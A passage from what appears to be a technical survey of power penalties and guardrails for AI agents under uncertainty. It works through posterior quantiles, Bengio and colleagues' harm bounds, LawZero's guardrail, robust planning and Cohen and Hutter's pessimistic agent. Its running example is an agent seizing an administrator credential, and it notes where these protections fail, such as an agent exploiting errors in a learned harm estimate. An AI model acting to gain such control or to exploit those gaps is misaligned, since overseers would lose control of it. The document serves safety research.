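| Averaged model | 0.07 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| Average across models | 0.07 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| 95% quantile | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
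| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

With a task reward of 0.3 and λ = 1, the quantile and tail-mean charges both stop the agent from taking the credential when model 2 has a probability of 10%, but only the tail mean does so at 4%. The quantile drops from 0.7 to 0 as soon as the probability falls to 5%, however much power model 2 involves. The tail mean falls gradually, and the agent starts taking the credential when the probability drops below about 2.1%.

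The choice matters less when the posterior is smooth. The maintenance command described earlier gives administrator rights with unknown probability p, so its charge is 0.7p. If every value of p was equally probable beforehand, the charges after a run of failures are as follows.

| Earlier runs, all without success | Average | 95% quantile | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
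| 30 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| 300 | 0.0023 | 0.0069 | 0.0092 |

The quantile is nearly the same as the confidence bound from counting, which was 0.067 after 30 failures. A different prior could change the quantile a lot. If the designer thought such commands either always work or never do, a single failure would reduce the charge to zero.

The margins discussed earlier often failed for the action the agent picked. A 95% posterior quantile covers that action too, because the agent chooses using the same data that the posterior takes into account. But this holds only if the prior matches how often dangerous credentials actually turn up. If their prior probability is 1% and their real frequency is 10%, the quantile does not protect against them.

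### Two doors and one try

The first two charges are the same for the credential because the agent can try the login and see what it opens. They differ when the agent has to know something before it acts. Suppose an agent can try only one of two doors. Its goal, worth 1, is behind one of them, and it gives each door a probability of one-half.

In the averaged model, each door leads to the goal half the time, so attainable utility is 0.5. In the model where the goal is behind the left door, the best policy is to try that door, so attainable utility is 1. The same is true for the right door. Since attainable utility is 1 in both models, its average, quantile and tail mean across them are also 1.

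Attainable utility in the averaged model can never exceed the average across models. Let π be the best policy for the averaged model, and let w_m be the probability of model m. The expected return of a fixed policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its returns in the separate models, and in each model π does at most as well as that model's own best policy. So

V(averaged model) = Σ w_m · V_m(π) ≤ Σ w_m · max over π′ of V_m(π′)

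In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proves this for general environments, where what happens next can depend on the entire history.

The proof assumes that one world model is true throughout. The inequality can fail if a programmer instead averages the models' transition probabilities at every step. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability, and an agent may try it twice. The agent's chance of getting through is 50%, because the second try always repeats the first. Averaged transitions treat the tries as independent, which gives 75%. Dimitrakakis (2011) likewise notes in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* that a policy's value under averaged transitions generally differs from its average value across models.

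The average across models, 1, describes an agent that may later learn which door works. The 0.5 describes an agent that has to choose now, knowing only what it knows now. If the world models included a sign saying which door to use, the best policy in the averaged model would read it first, and the averaged model would give 1 as well. The trouble comes from learning that the models leave out. An operator might tell the agent which door to use, or its developers might train it on new data. The average across models allows for this by assuming that the agent learns the truth for free before acting. That overstates the power of an agent that never learns, but for a power penalty it is the safer mistake. (The valve with swapped wires had the same problem.)

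The average across models is also easier to compute. Dimitrakakis points out that finding the best policy for an agent that learns as it goes is intractable even with a finite list of models. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) estimates the average by drawing models at random from the posterior, planning in each one separately and averaging the optimal values. The same draws can be used to estimate the quantile and the tail mean, but they can miss improbable models. If the dangerous model has a probability of 1%, the agent needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

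### The most cautious plausible theory

A posterior quantile is reliable on average over the worlds that the prior describes, but a designer may want a guarantee for the agent's actual world, whichever that is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives two such guarantees for the probability that an action causes harm. Their intended use is in a guardrail, a check that blocks an action when the upper bound on this probability is too high.

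The argument starts from a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only that member predicts, but the committee's highest prediction of harm is always at least as high as the right member's. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the agent has to decide how plausible a theory must be before taking its prediction of harm into account.

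The first result is for independent data, meaning that every observation comes from the same fixed distribution and does not depend on earlier ones. The list of theories can be infinite but must be countable, and the prior has to give the true theory m* more than zero probability. For an action in some context, the agent picks the theory m̃ that maximizes

P(m | D) · P(harm | m, D)

With probability 1, there is some number of observations N after which the harm predicted by m̃ is always at least the harm predicted by the true theory.

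The proof is short. As independent data accumulate, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1, so from some point on it is the most probable theory. Write f(m) for the harm that theory m predicts. Then

P(m* | D)·f(m̃) ≥ P(m̃ | D)·f(m̃) ≥ P(m* | D)·f(m*)

The first step holds because m* is the most probable theory, and the second because m̃ maximizes the product. Dividing by P(m* | D) gives f(m̃) ≥ f(m*).

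Bengio and colleagues state this argument as a lemma for any bounded, non-negative function f of the theory and the data (with a technical condition that practical functions meet), so f need not be a probability of harm. Attainable utility is such a function if the auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so is AUP's penalty without the scale. The first result therefore also gives an upper bound on power, although Bengio and colleagues do not apply it this way. N depends only on the posterior, so once the agent reaches N, the bound holds for every action and every auxiliary goal.

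This guarantee is weaker than it looks. It applies only from N onward, when the true theory is already the most probable one, so an agent that used the most probable theory would also have exactly the right charge. The rule guarantees nothing before N, when caution would help, and the agent can't tell whether it has reached N.

The other reason is that the result requires the theories to predict different distributions of data. The two world models of the credential agree about everything except what happens when someone uses it. If nobody in the data ever uses it, the odds stay at 9:1 and the result doesn't apply. This will often happen with a power penalty, because a designer would rather not have the agent collect data by acquiring power.

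### A set that keeps the true theory

An agent's data are not independent, because what it observes depends on what it has done. The second result allows for this dependence and for theories that make identical predictions about the data.

Consider the number 1/P(m* | D), which is large when the agent has nearly ruled out the true theory. If the next observation is z, Bayes' rule turns it into

[1/P(m* | D)] · [Σ P(m | D)·P(z | m, D)] / P(z | m*, D)

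Observing z multiplies 1/P(m* | D), the inverse of the true model's posterior probability, by P(z | D)/P(z | m*, D). Weighting this factor by the true probability of z, P(z | m*, D), cancels the denominator and leaves P(z | D), which sums to at most 1 over all z. The expected value of 1/P(m* | D) therefore never rises, which makes it a supermartingale.

Ville's inequality says that a positive supermartingale has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share whose price is not expected to rise. If it had more than a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold, anyone could make money on average by buying it and waiting. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

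P(m* | D) ≥ δ · P(m*) at every time step

For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior probability never falls below 0.005.

No better bound of this form is possible in general. Suppose the true theory gives probability δ to some event at the first observation, a rival theory gives it probability 1, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. The event happens with probability δ. If it does, and the true theory had a low prior, its posterior probability drops to roughly δ times that prior and stays there.

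The agent can use this to build a set of plausible theories. It lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps the nth one if

P(mₙ | D) ≥ α · [P(m₁ | D) + … + P(mₙ | D)]

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A theory stays in the set if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. When α is 1, only the top theory is sure to remain, and a smaller α lets in more. The set is always finite, even if the list of theories is not. It differs from a credible set, which keeps adding theories until they hold a chosen share of the posterior probability. A 90% credible set for the credential would contain only world model 1.

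The sum in brackets is never more than 1, so any theory with a posterior probability of at least α is in the set. If

α < δ · P(m*)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the set at every time step. The highest harm predicted by any theory in the set is then at least the true probability of harm, for every action the agent might consider.

This result extends to power even more easily than the first. If the true theory is in the set, the maximum of any function over the set is at least that function's true value. The agent can therefore calculate the change in attainable utility under each theory and use the largest as its penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, this penalty is at least the true change for every action, auxiliary goal and time step simultaneously, so it needs no extra margin for the number of comparisons. Again, Bengio and colleagues prove the result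 for harm and do not apply it to power.

The condition on α is hard to apply because the designer doesn't know which theory is true, and so doesn't know its prior probability. With a thousand theories of equal prior probability and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005. Hutter discusses a prior that gives each theory a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If K is 100 for the true theory, then with the same δ, α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², and the set could include an enormous number of far-fetched theories.

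### The credential again

The first rule gives different answers for the credential depending on which function the agent bounds. The table uses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Function to bound | Product for model 1 | Product for model 2 | Model chosen | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attainable utility | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Attainable utility itself | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1 | 0 |

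Both functions meet the conditions of the lemma, but the agent takes the credential under the second. World model 1 is chosen in that case because it gives the agent some attainable utility whether or not it takes the credential. Model 2 would need a probability above 2/11, or about 18%, to be chosen. A power penalty should therefore use the change in attainable utility.

Even then, the penalty for a credential can fall sharply when the credential becomes slightly more powerful. Suppose model 2 has a probability of only 1%. The agent still picks it, because the product for model 1 is zero, and the penalty is 0.7. Now suppose that the credential also raises attainable utility by 0.01 under model 1. The products become 0.0099 for model 1 and 0.007 for model 2, so the agent picks model 1 and the penalty falls by a factor of 70, to 0.01.

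The second rule doesn't have this problem, because it uses probabilities only to decide which models are in the set. Model 1 is always in the set, and model 2 is included if 0.1 ≥ α × (0.9 + 0.1), which means α is at most 0.1. The charge is then 0.7, and for any larger α it is 0. If α is exactly 0.1, a single observation that slightly favours model 1 would remove model 2. If 0.9 and 0.1 were also the prior probabilities, the guarantee with δ = 0.05 would require α to be below 0.005, so model 2 would stay in the set despite some misleading evidence against it.

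(Bengio and colleagues also give a version without a set, which divides the largest product by δ·P(m*). For the credential this comes to 0.07/0.005 = 14. Attainable utility can't change by more than 1, so this bound is valid but useless.)

### Exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. Their bandit had 10 arms, each with ten binary features that the agent could see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features were worth a point. The reward for choosing an arm was its number of points plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists was a theory, and the agent started with equal probability on each.

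The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a reward exceeded a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at the average value of the best arm, so the agent was drawn towards the arms most likely to cause an explosion. They compare this to a company whose profits conflict with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

All four guardrails blocked an arm if its estimated probability of an explosion was above a limit C, and they differed only in the estimate:

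- one cheated by using the true theory
- one used the posterior average
- one used the theory that maximized probability times harm, as in the first result
- one used the worst theory in the α set, as in the second result

If a guardrail blocked every arm, the episode ended.

With a small enough C, the cheating guardrail had almost no deaths and the posterior average had none. At C = 0.1, deaths were common even for the cheating guardrail because risks add up over an episode. An agent that took a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps would die 93% of the time. The posterior average also led to frequent deaths at higher limits and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

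The results for the α set depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. This riskier behaviour earned more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the agent died so early that its reward fell. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward, even with a higher C. For values in between, the α set performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The guardrail based on the first result was about as cautious as the α set with a low α, although its assumptions did not hold here.

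So pessimism had no clear advantage over a plain average in this experiment. But the setup favored the average, because the researchers drew the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent used as its prior. A predicted 5% risk therefore led to an explosion about 5% of the time. An agent on a real network would not have such a prior, and the experiment doesn't show how the guardrails compare when the prior is wrong.

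A second test measured how often the α set gave a valid upper bound, using an agent that picked arms at random and could not die. The theory guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − α/P(m*). Here that is 1 − 1,024α, which is positive only when α is below about 0.001. The actual rate was well above the guarantee for larger values of α. But for arms whose true probability of exploding was one-half, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. A high average success rate can therefore hide failures on the most powerful actions, so a designer who tests a bound on power should check those actions separately.

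### Overcaution and intractable posteriors

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of data, so the agent can't rule them out. When estimating power, for example, such a theory might predict that a certain text file will unlock the whole network next year. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's work on pessimistic agents.

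The second problem is that nobody can compute the posterior exactly outside toy examples like the bandit. One proposal is to train a neural network to estimate it, so that the slow part of the calculation happens in advance. Bengio argues in the post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power, without needing unlimited data. More computing power would then reduce errors in calculating the posterior, but if the data leave a 10% chance that the credential belongs to an administrator, even an exact calculation will give 10%.

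The α set is much harder to approximate than the posterior, because it depends on improbable theories that random draws tend to miss. With α just under 0.00005, as the guarantee would require in the bandit with δ = 0.05, the agent would need about 60,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding a theory that only just qualifies. A power penalty requires more computation, since the agent has to plan for every auxiliary goal in every theory it finds. Bengio and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn to propose actions that exploit errors in the learned estimate, and a penalized agent would have the same incentive.

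### LawZero's guardrail

Bengio and colleagues published the harm bounds at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. A month earlier, Bengio had launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), which describes LawZero's guardrail as still being built. LawZero's design, the Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language and has no goals of its own.

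*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's guardrail, which compares the Predictor's probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount. Like AUP, the guardrail measures an action against a baseline of doing nothing. It uses the posterior average rather than a maximum over theories.

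Using log-odds makes that average more cautious about small probabilities. Suppose the harmful event is that the agent holds administrator rights, and the lowest allowed probability is 0.001 (the method needs a floor to avoid infinite values). If taking the credential raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the log-odds rise by 4.7, and if it raises the probability only to 0.01, they rise by 2.3. The average charge in the earlier table fell by a factor of ten between the same two probabilities, while this one falls by only about half. A lower floor would make both increases larger.

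The paper's examples of harmful events include one that is close to power, in which the system has concentrated economic, computational or political resources in a single actor, possibly itself, beyond some threshold. Attainable utility concerns what the agent could do, but this event requires that the concentration has already happened. An agent that holds an administrator's credential but hasn't used it may not have caused the event. The paper also notes that many answers, each within the limit, could together greatly increase risk, and it assumes without proof that they don't.

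Its main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a Predictor that would cause serious harm by underestimating danger across many answers. The bound is the share of such Predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both numbers are small but gives no way to calculate either. It sets aside harm from mistakes due to missing data, and it leaves open whether the posterior itself captures the relevant dangers. The earlier paper took the maximum over plausible theories to handle those cases, so the new theorem does not replace the earlier bounds. For future work, the paper suggests estimating the Predictor's error and adjusting the guardrail's threshold to match.

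Current language models can't readily replace such a Predictor. A true posterior obeys the law of total probability, so the probability it gives directly for an event must match the average over the event's possible explanations. LawZero's training penalizes violations of this rule. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether ordinary language models obey it without such training. The paper cites earlier findings that their probability judgements break even simpler rules, such as the rule that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. A charge calculated from such judgements could change with the wording of the question.

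## Worst-case sets of world models

Once a world model was in the α set, its probability no longer mattered. Robust planning starts from such a set, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy whose lowest return across the models in the set is highest. The set can come from confidence regions, a posterior or a designer's judgement.

### Planning for the worst model

Suppose that for each state s and action a, the agent knows only that the distribution over next states lies somewhere in a set P(s, a). The robust value of a state for goal R is then

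V_low(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·V_low(s′)

The agent repeats this update until the values converge. Replacing the minimum over p with a maximum gives V_high, the value needed for auxiliary goals. The UCRL2 planner works this way, with confidence regions as the sets.

In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) proves that the main results of ordinary planning carry over to robust planning. For example, the best robust policy needs only the current state and never has to randomize. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) independently develop a similar method and report that it adds robustness "at practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's tests, which used unoptimized code, robust planning took about twice as long as ordinary planning for 500 states and nearly five times as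 long for 2,000.

Iyengar also tested how robustness affects returns in a problem where an agent watches a random process and decides when to stop and collect a payoff. With 95% confidence sets, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated transitions were right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case.

### A separate worst case for every state

The update above picks the worst distribution for each state and action independently. A set that allows this is called rectangular. Rectangularity makes planning tractable because the agent can handle one state at a time, but the resulting worst-case world model can combine distributions that are inconsistent with each other.

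Suppose an agent has to pass two security checks to gain administrator rights. Under one world model, the first check is lax and lets the agent through 90% of the time, while the second is strict and lets it through 10% of the time. Under the other model, the first is strict and the second is lax. The agent's chance of passing both is 9% under either model. A rectangular planner that computes the agent's highest possible power treats both checks as lax, so it puts the chance of passing both at 81%. If administrator rights raise attainable utility from 0.2 to 0.9, the penalty for trying to gain them is 0.57 instead of 0.06.

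The error grows with the number of steps. If there are ten checks, and each model has five lax ones and five strict ones, the true chance is about 6 in a million, but the rectangular planner estimates 35%.

Iyengar gives the example of an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportions are. But a rectangular planner can assume there are no green balls when it calculates the first step and no blue ones for the second. If the number of blue balls can be anything from 0 to 60, the planner will consider any chance of red from 1/9 to 1.

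### Smaller sets from a posterior

A designer can reduce overcaution by making the sets smaller. Petrik and Russel (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, compare three ways of building the sets from data. The first is a confidence region like Strehl and Littman's. The second is a Bayesian credible region, the smallest region of the same shape that holds enough of the posterior probability.

Their own method, RSVF, makes the set smaller still. A region that covers the true distribution has to be wide in every direction, but a bound on a return depends only on the direction that changes the return. If the values of the next states are known, a single posterior quantile of the expected value is enough, and the set doesn't have to contain the true distribution. In practice, the values and the set depend on each other, so RSVF starts with a guess at the values, builds a set that is safe for them,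 and plans again. If the set doesn't cover the new values, RSVF adds them to the list of values it must cover and repeats.

Suppose a script can end in ten ways, one of which gives the agent administrator rights, and each has happened 100 times in 1,000 runs. The table shows 95% upper bounds on the chance of gaining the rights, with a uniform prior for the Bayesian methods.

| Method | Upper bound on the chance | Charge |
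|---|---|---|
| Confidence region | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Credible region | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Quantile for known values | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The observed frequency of 0.10 would give a charge of 0.07, so the last method removes most of the excess.

Petrik and Russel tested lower bounds on returns, but the argument also works for upper bounds. In one test, a single action led to five states with known values. Bounds with 95% confidence may fail 5% of the time, and RSVF's failed at that rate. The bounds from confidence and credible regions never failed, so they were more cautious than necessary. On two full planning problems, no robust method's bounds failed, including RSVF's. An earlier version, Russel and Petrik's *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), found RSVF's bounds tighter than those from credible regions by almost a factor of two on a model of an invasive species. The paper attributes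 the remaining caution partly to rectangularity and partly to requiring every state's bound to hold at once.

The follow-up *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even credible regions optimized for the task can give worse policies than necessary. Directly finding the policy with the best posterior quantile is NP-hard, so researchers use rectangular sets instead.

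RSVF helps less with a power penalty than with a single task, because each auxiliary goal has its own value function. The agent has to build either a separate set for each goal or one set that is safe for all of them. A credible region is larger, but the same region works for every goal.

### One worst model or two

An agent that is cautious about both its task and its power has to combine two worst cases. Let R_m be a policy's expected task return under world model m, and C_m its charge. The agent can take the worst values separately or look for one worst model:

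Separate = (min over m of R_m) − λ · (max over m of C_m)

Joint = min over m of (R_m − λ·C_m)

The joint value is never lower than the separate one, because the model with the lowest R_m − λ·C_m has a return no lower than the lowest in the set and a charge no higher than the highest. The two values are equal only if some model has both the lowest return and the highest charge.

Suppose λ is 1 and a credential belongs to either an administrator or a guest. The credential would save the agent a great deal of work if it belongs to the administrator, and very little if it belongs to the guest.

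| World model | Task reward | Charge | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's credential | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Guest's credential | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Separate worst cases combined | 0.05 | 0.7 | −0.65 |

With a joint worst case, taking the credential is worth 0.05 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent takes it. With separate worst cases, it refuses, because the calculation then uses a credential found in neither world model, one that is nearly useless for the task yet gives access to the whole network. This mismatch is likely to be common, since access that gives an agent more power usually also helps with its task.

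The joint rule is right if λ states how much power the designer would accept for a given reward. But it lets a high reward in the dangerous world offset the danger there. If the true reward under the administrator model were 0.6 and the agent overestimated it as 0.8, the agent would take a credential that the joint rule would have rejected given the true reward. A designer who doesn't trust the reward estimates therefore has some reason to prefer the separate rule. With a fixed limit on the charge instead of a weighted penalty, the designer doesn't have to choose between the two rules, because the charge must stay below the limit under every model, whatever the reward.

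The joint rule is easy to apply to a short list of models. For continuous sets, the agent has to find a single model that is both bad for its task policy and good for the best policy for an auxiliary goal. State-by-state robust planning can't do this, because the distribution that is worst for the task policy in a given state may not be the one that is best for the auxiliary policy. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh proved that a problem of the same form, worst-case comparison with a baseline, is NP-hard.

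### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

A pessimistic agent can avoid gaining power without a power penalty. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design one that starts with a prior over a countable list of world models, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. At every step, the agent

- ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until they hold more than a share β of its belief
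- finds the policy whose lowest expected return among those models is highest
- decides whether to let a mentor choose the next action instead

The mentor is a human or a policy that the designer already trusts. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and computes the return from following that mentor in that world. It defers if this return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case return is zero.

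In the unlabelled credential example, the harmless world model has probability 0.9 and the other has probability 0.1. An agent with β = 0.8 would consider only the harmless model, while one with β = 0.95 would consider both. Considering both wouldn't by itself stop the agent from taking the credential, because administrator rights don't reduce its reward under either model. Cohen and Hutter's protection comes from a much larger set of models.

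Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognize from the history and the next action, within limits on time and memory. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time:

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The mentor may still cause E. As β approaches 1, the probability approaches 1.

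The proof uses a model μ_E, a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The list contains this twin because it takes only a little more computation than the true model. The two fit the data equally well until E happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, c_E. The same inequality that Bengio and colleagues later used for their harm bounds shows that the true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. The twin's probability is therefore unlikely to fall to 1 − β, and while it stays above that, the twin must be among the models the agent considers.

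Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so any policy that causes E now has a worst-case return of zero. If some other policy does better, the agent follows it; otherwise, it defers to the mentor.

Let E be the event that the agent first gains administrative control of its network. The agent avoids E because one of the models it takes seriously predicts that all reward ends when E happens, and nothing it experiences before then can refute this. It does so without computing its power, and nobody has to define administrative control or choose auxiliary goals. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with the same probability, no unprecedented event of this kind is useful to the agent as a means to reward. Power is mostly valuable as a means, so this result removes the usual reason for seeking it.

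The required β can be very close to 1. The product c_E · w(μ) is the prior probability of the twin. If that is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs 1 − β to be at most 0.00001. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can act alone at first, so that the true model already has a high probability when the agent takes over, but this doesn't raise c_E. If describing the event takes 20 extra bits, c_E is roughly one in a million under a prior that halves with every bit. Even an agent otherwise almost certain of the true model would then need 1 − β to be about 10⁻⁸.

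The event also has to be recognizable when the agent acts. If an administrator's credential looks like any other, a program that recognizes it must contain a list of administrators' credentials, which makes the twin longer and less probable. A simpler event, such as using any new credential, would include using an administrator's, but an agent that avoids all new credentials will also avoid harmless ones until the mentor has used them.

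The protection ends the first time the event occurs. If the mentor once logs in as an administrator to install an update and the agent keeps receiving reward, the twin is refuted. The theorem then no longer covers administrator logins, and the agent could log in as an administrator every day. The theorem would still cover a narrower event, such as deleting another user's account, if that had never happened.

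Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's expected return eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's and the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. The proofs rely on the fact that, after a long time, every model still in the set correctly predicts the results of the agent's own policy. The proofs don't establish how long either outcome takes, and they assume that the lists contain the true world and the mentor's true policy.

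The agent can also differ from its mentor in ways that matter. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time, however high β is. That difference is harmless, but an agent could likewise use administrator rights often even if its mentor rarely does.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only for very simple lists of models. The algorithm in their appendix goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon. With a discount rate of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ sequences.

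### Imprecise probability

Bayesian agents can become confident in a wrong model if none of their models is right. Suppose an agent has two models of a maintenance command. In the first, the command gives administrator rights on 1% of runs, and in the second, on 30%. The true rate is 8%. After 200 runs and 16 successes, the odds have moved by a factor of about 11,600 in favour of the first model, although it predicted only two successes. A credible set would then normally drop the second model, and the charge would be 0.007 instead of the correct 0.056. More data would make the agent even more confident in the first model.

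Imprecise probability allows a model to be less specific. For example, a single model could give a range of 1% to 30% for how often the command works, without specifying where in that range the rate lies or whether it stays the same. This model is true, and the highest charge it allows is 0.21.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a theory of learning with such models. It defines an imprecise belief as a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the expected reward as the lowest expectation over the distributions in the set. Each model assigns such a set to every action. The actual distribution can be any member of the set each time, and can depend on the agent's earlier actions. A model is true if the actual distribution always lies in its set, so several models can be true at once. In the maintenance example, "between 5% and 10%"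 would also be true, and more useful.

They take this approach because an exact model of the physical world would be far too complex for any agent in it. A household robot, for instance, can predict its own movements with ordinary probabilities but can only give a range for what people will do. Similarly, an agent on a network may be able to predict exactly what a command will do, but not whether an administrator would approve its request for more access.

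Appel and Kosoy measure regret, the gap between the reward the agent earns and what the best policy could guarantee under a true model. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, they prove a bound on total regret of

H·√(S³·A·T)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) instead of √T. If the return can be as large as H, the average shortfall drops to 1% of the maximum after about 10,000·S³·A episodes, which is 10¹⁴ for 1,000 states and 10 actions. They don't give a computationally efficient algorithm.

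Low regret is also a weaker guarantee than Cohen and Hutter's. It limits the total loss over many episodes but lets the agent make early mistakes and learn from them, and gaining control of the network could be one of those mistakes. The two results help with different parts of the problem: imprecise models make it easier for the agent to have a true model, while the pessimistic agent avoids particular events from the start.

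### Whether the set contains the truth

All these guarantees assume that the set contains the true world, or at least a true imprecise model. An upper bound on power needs less, because it holds for an action if at least one model in the set gives that action a charge at least as high as the true one, even if the model is wrong about everything else. RSVF relies on a similar fact when it leaves the true distribution out of its sets.

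Part of Cohen and Hutter's protection can also work when none of the agent's models is true. Suppose an agent has a finite list of N ordinary models, each with a twin in which reward ends at event E, and each twin starts with c times the probability of its original. That ratio stays at c until E happens. The N originals have a total posterior probability of 1/(1 + c), so the most probable one has at least 1/(N·(1 + c)), and its twin has at least c/(N·(1 + c)). If 1 − β is smaller than the twin's minimum, some twin is always in the set, and the agent will either avoid E or defer to the mentor. For 1,000 models and c = 0.01, 1 − β has to be below about 0.0000099.

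The list still needs a twin for the right event. If the twins end reward when the agent types an administrator's password, they don't protect against an agent that gains the same control through a billing account. The results on matching the mentor and on asking less often also depend on the true model being on the list, so an agent whose list lacks it might be safe but ask for help forever.

A designer can test part of the assumption against data. In the maintenance example, the 1% model gives 16 or more successes in 200 runs a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, so a simple check would have shown that the model was wrong. But such a check works only for actions that someone has tried. For an unused credential, every model in the set may fit the data and still give too low a charge.

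A set of world models is certain to contain an accurate model of an untried action only if it includes one in which that action gives complete control. If attainable utility lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing leaves it at 0.2, every untried action, even opening a new text file, then receives a penalty of 0.8.

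## How much caution to apply and what it costs

An agent that applies a penalty of 0.8 to every untried action will hardly ever try anything new. Its designer can make it less cautious by lowering the confidence level, so that the agent ignores more of the improbable world models when it computes a penalty, or by lowering the penalty weight λ, so that a given penalty cancels less reward.

### Confidence level or penalty weight

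For the unlabelled credential on its own, averaging over both world models with λ = 10 has the same effect as using the upper bound with λ = 1. Before multiplying by λ, the average gives a penalty of 0.07 and the upper bound gives 0.7. An agent with either setting therefore subtracts 0.7 and leaves the credential alone.

This no longer holds once the agent has other options. Suppose it could also open a guest account whose rights it knows exactly. Like the credential, the account adds 0.3 to the task reward, and it raises attainable utility by 0.07 under both world models.

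| Charge and weight | Penalty for the credential | Penalty for the guest account |
|---|---|---|
| Average, λ = 1 | 0.07 (takes it) | 0.07 (opens it) |
| Average, λ = 10 | 0.7 (refuses) | 0.7 (refuses) |
| Upper bound, λ = 1 | 0.7 (refuses) | 0.07 (opens it) |

A larger λ makes all power more expensive, including power the agent understands perfectly. A higher confidence level makes only uncertain power more expensive.

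Raising λ and switching from the average to the upper bound are interchangeable across a whole list of actions only if the bound is the same multiple of the average for each action. For maintenance commands that have failed in all of their 30 or more runs, the 95% bound is about three times the average however long the record, so tripling λ has the same effect as switching to the bound. But if a command has given administrator rights on 1,000 of 10,000 runs, its average charge is 0.07 and its 95% bound is about 0.073. Tripling λ would triple the penalty for that command, while switching to the bound would add only 5%.

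Raising λ has no effect when the charge is zero. The most probable world model gives the credential a charge of zero, and so does the 95% quantile when world model 2 has a probability of 4%. Raising the confidence level can increase the charge to at most 0.7, the highest value either model predicts, so the agent with λ = 1 took the credential when it was worth 0.8, and only a λ above 8/7 would have stopped it.

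Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly specified the task reward might be. The confidence level reflects distrust of the agent's world models. More data about the network will narrow the bounds and automatically reduce the caution that comes from this distrust. But the data gives no reason to trust the reward function more, so it doesn't justify lowering λ.

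### What AUP cost in grid worlds

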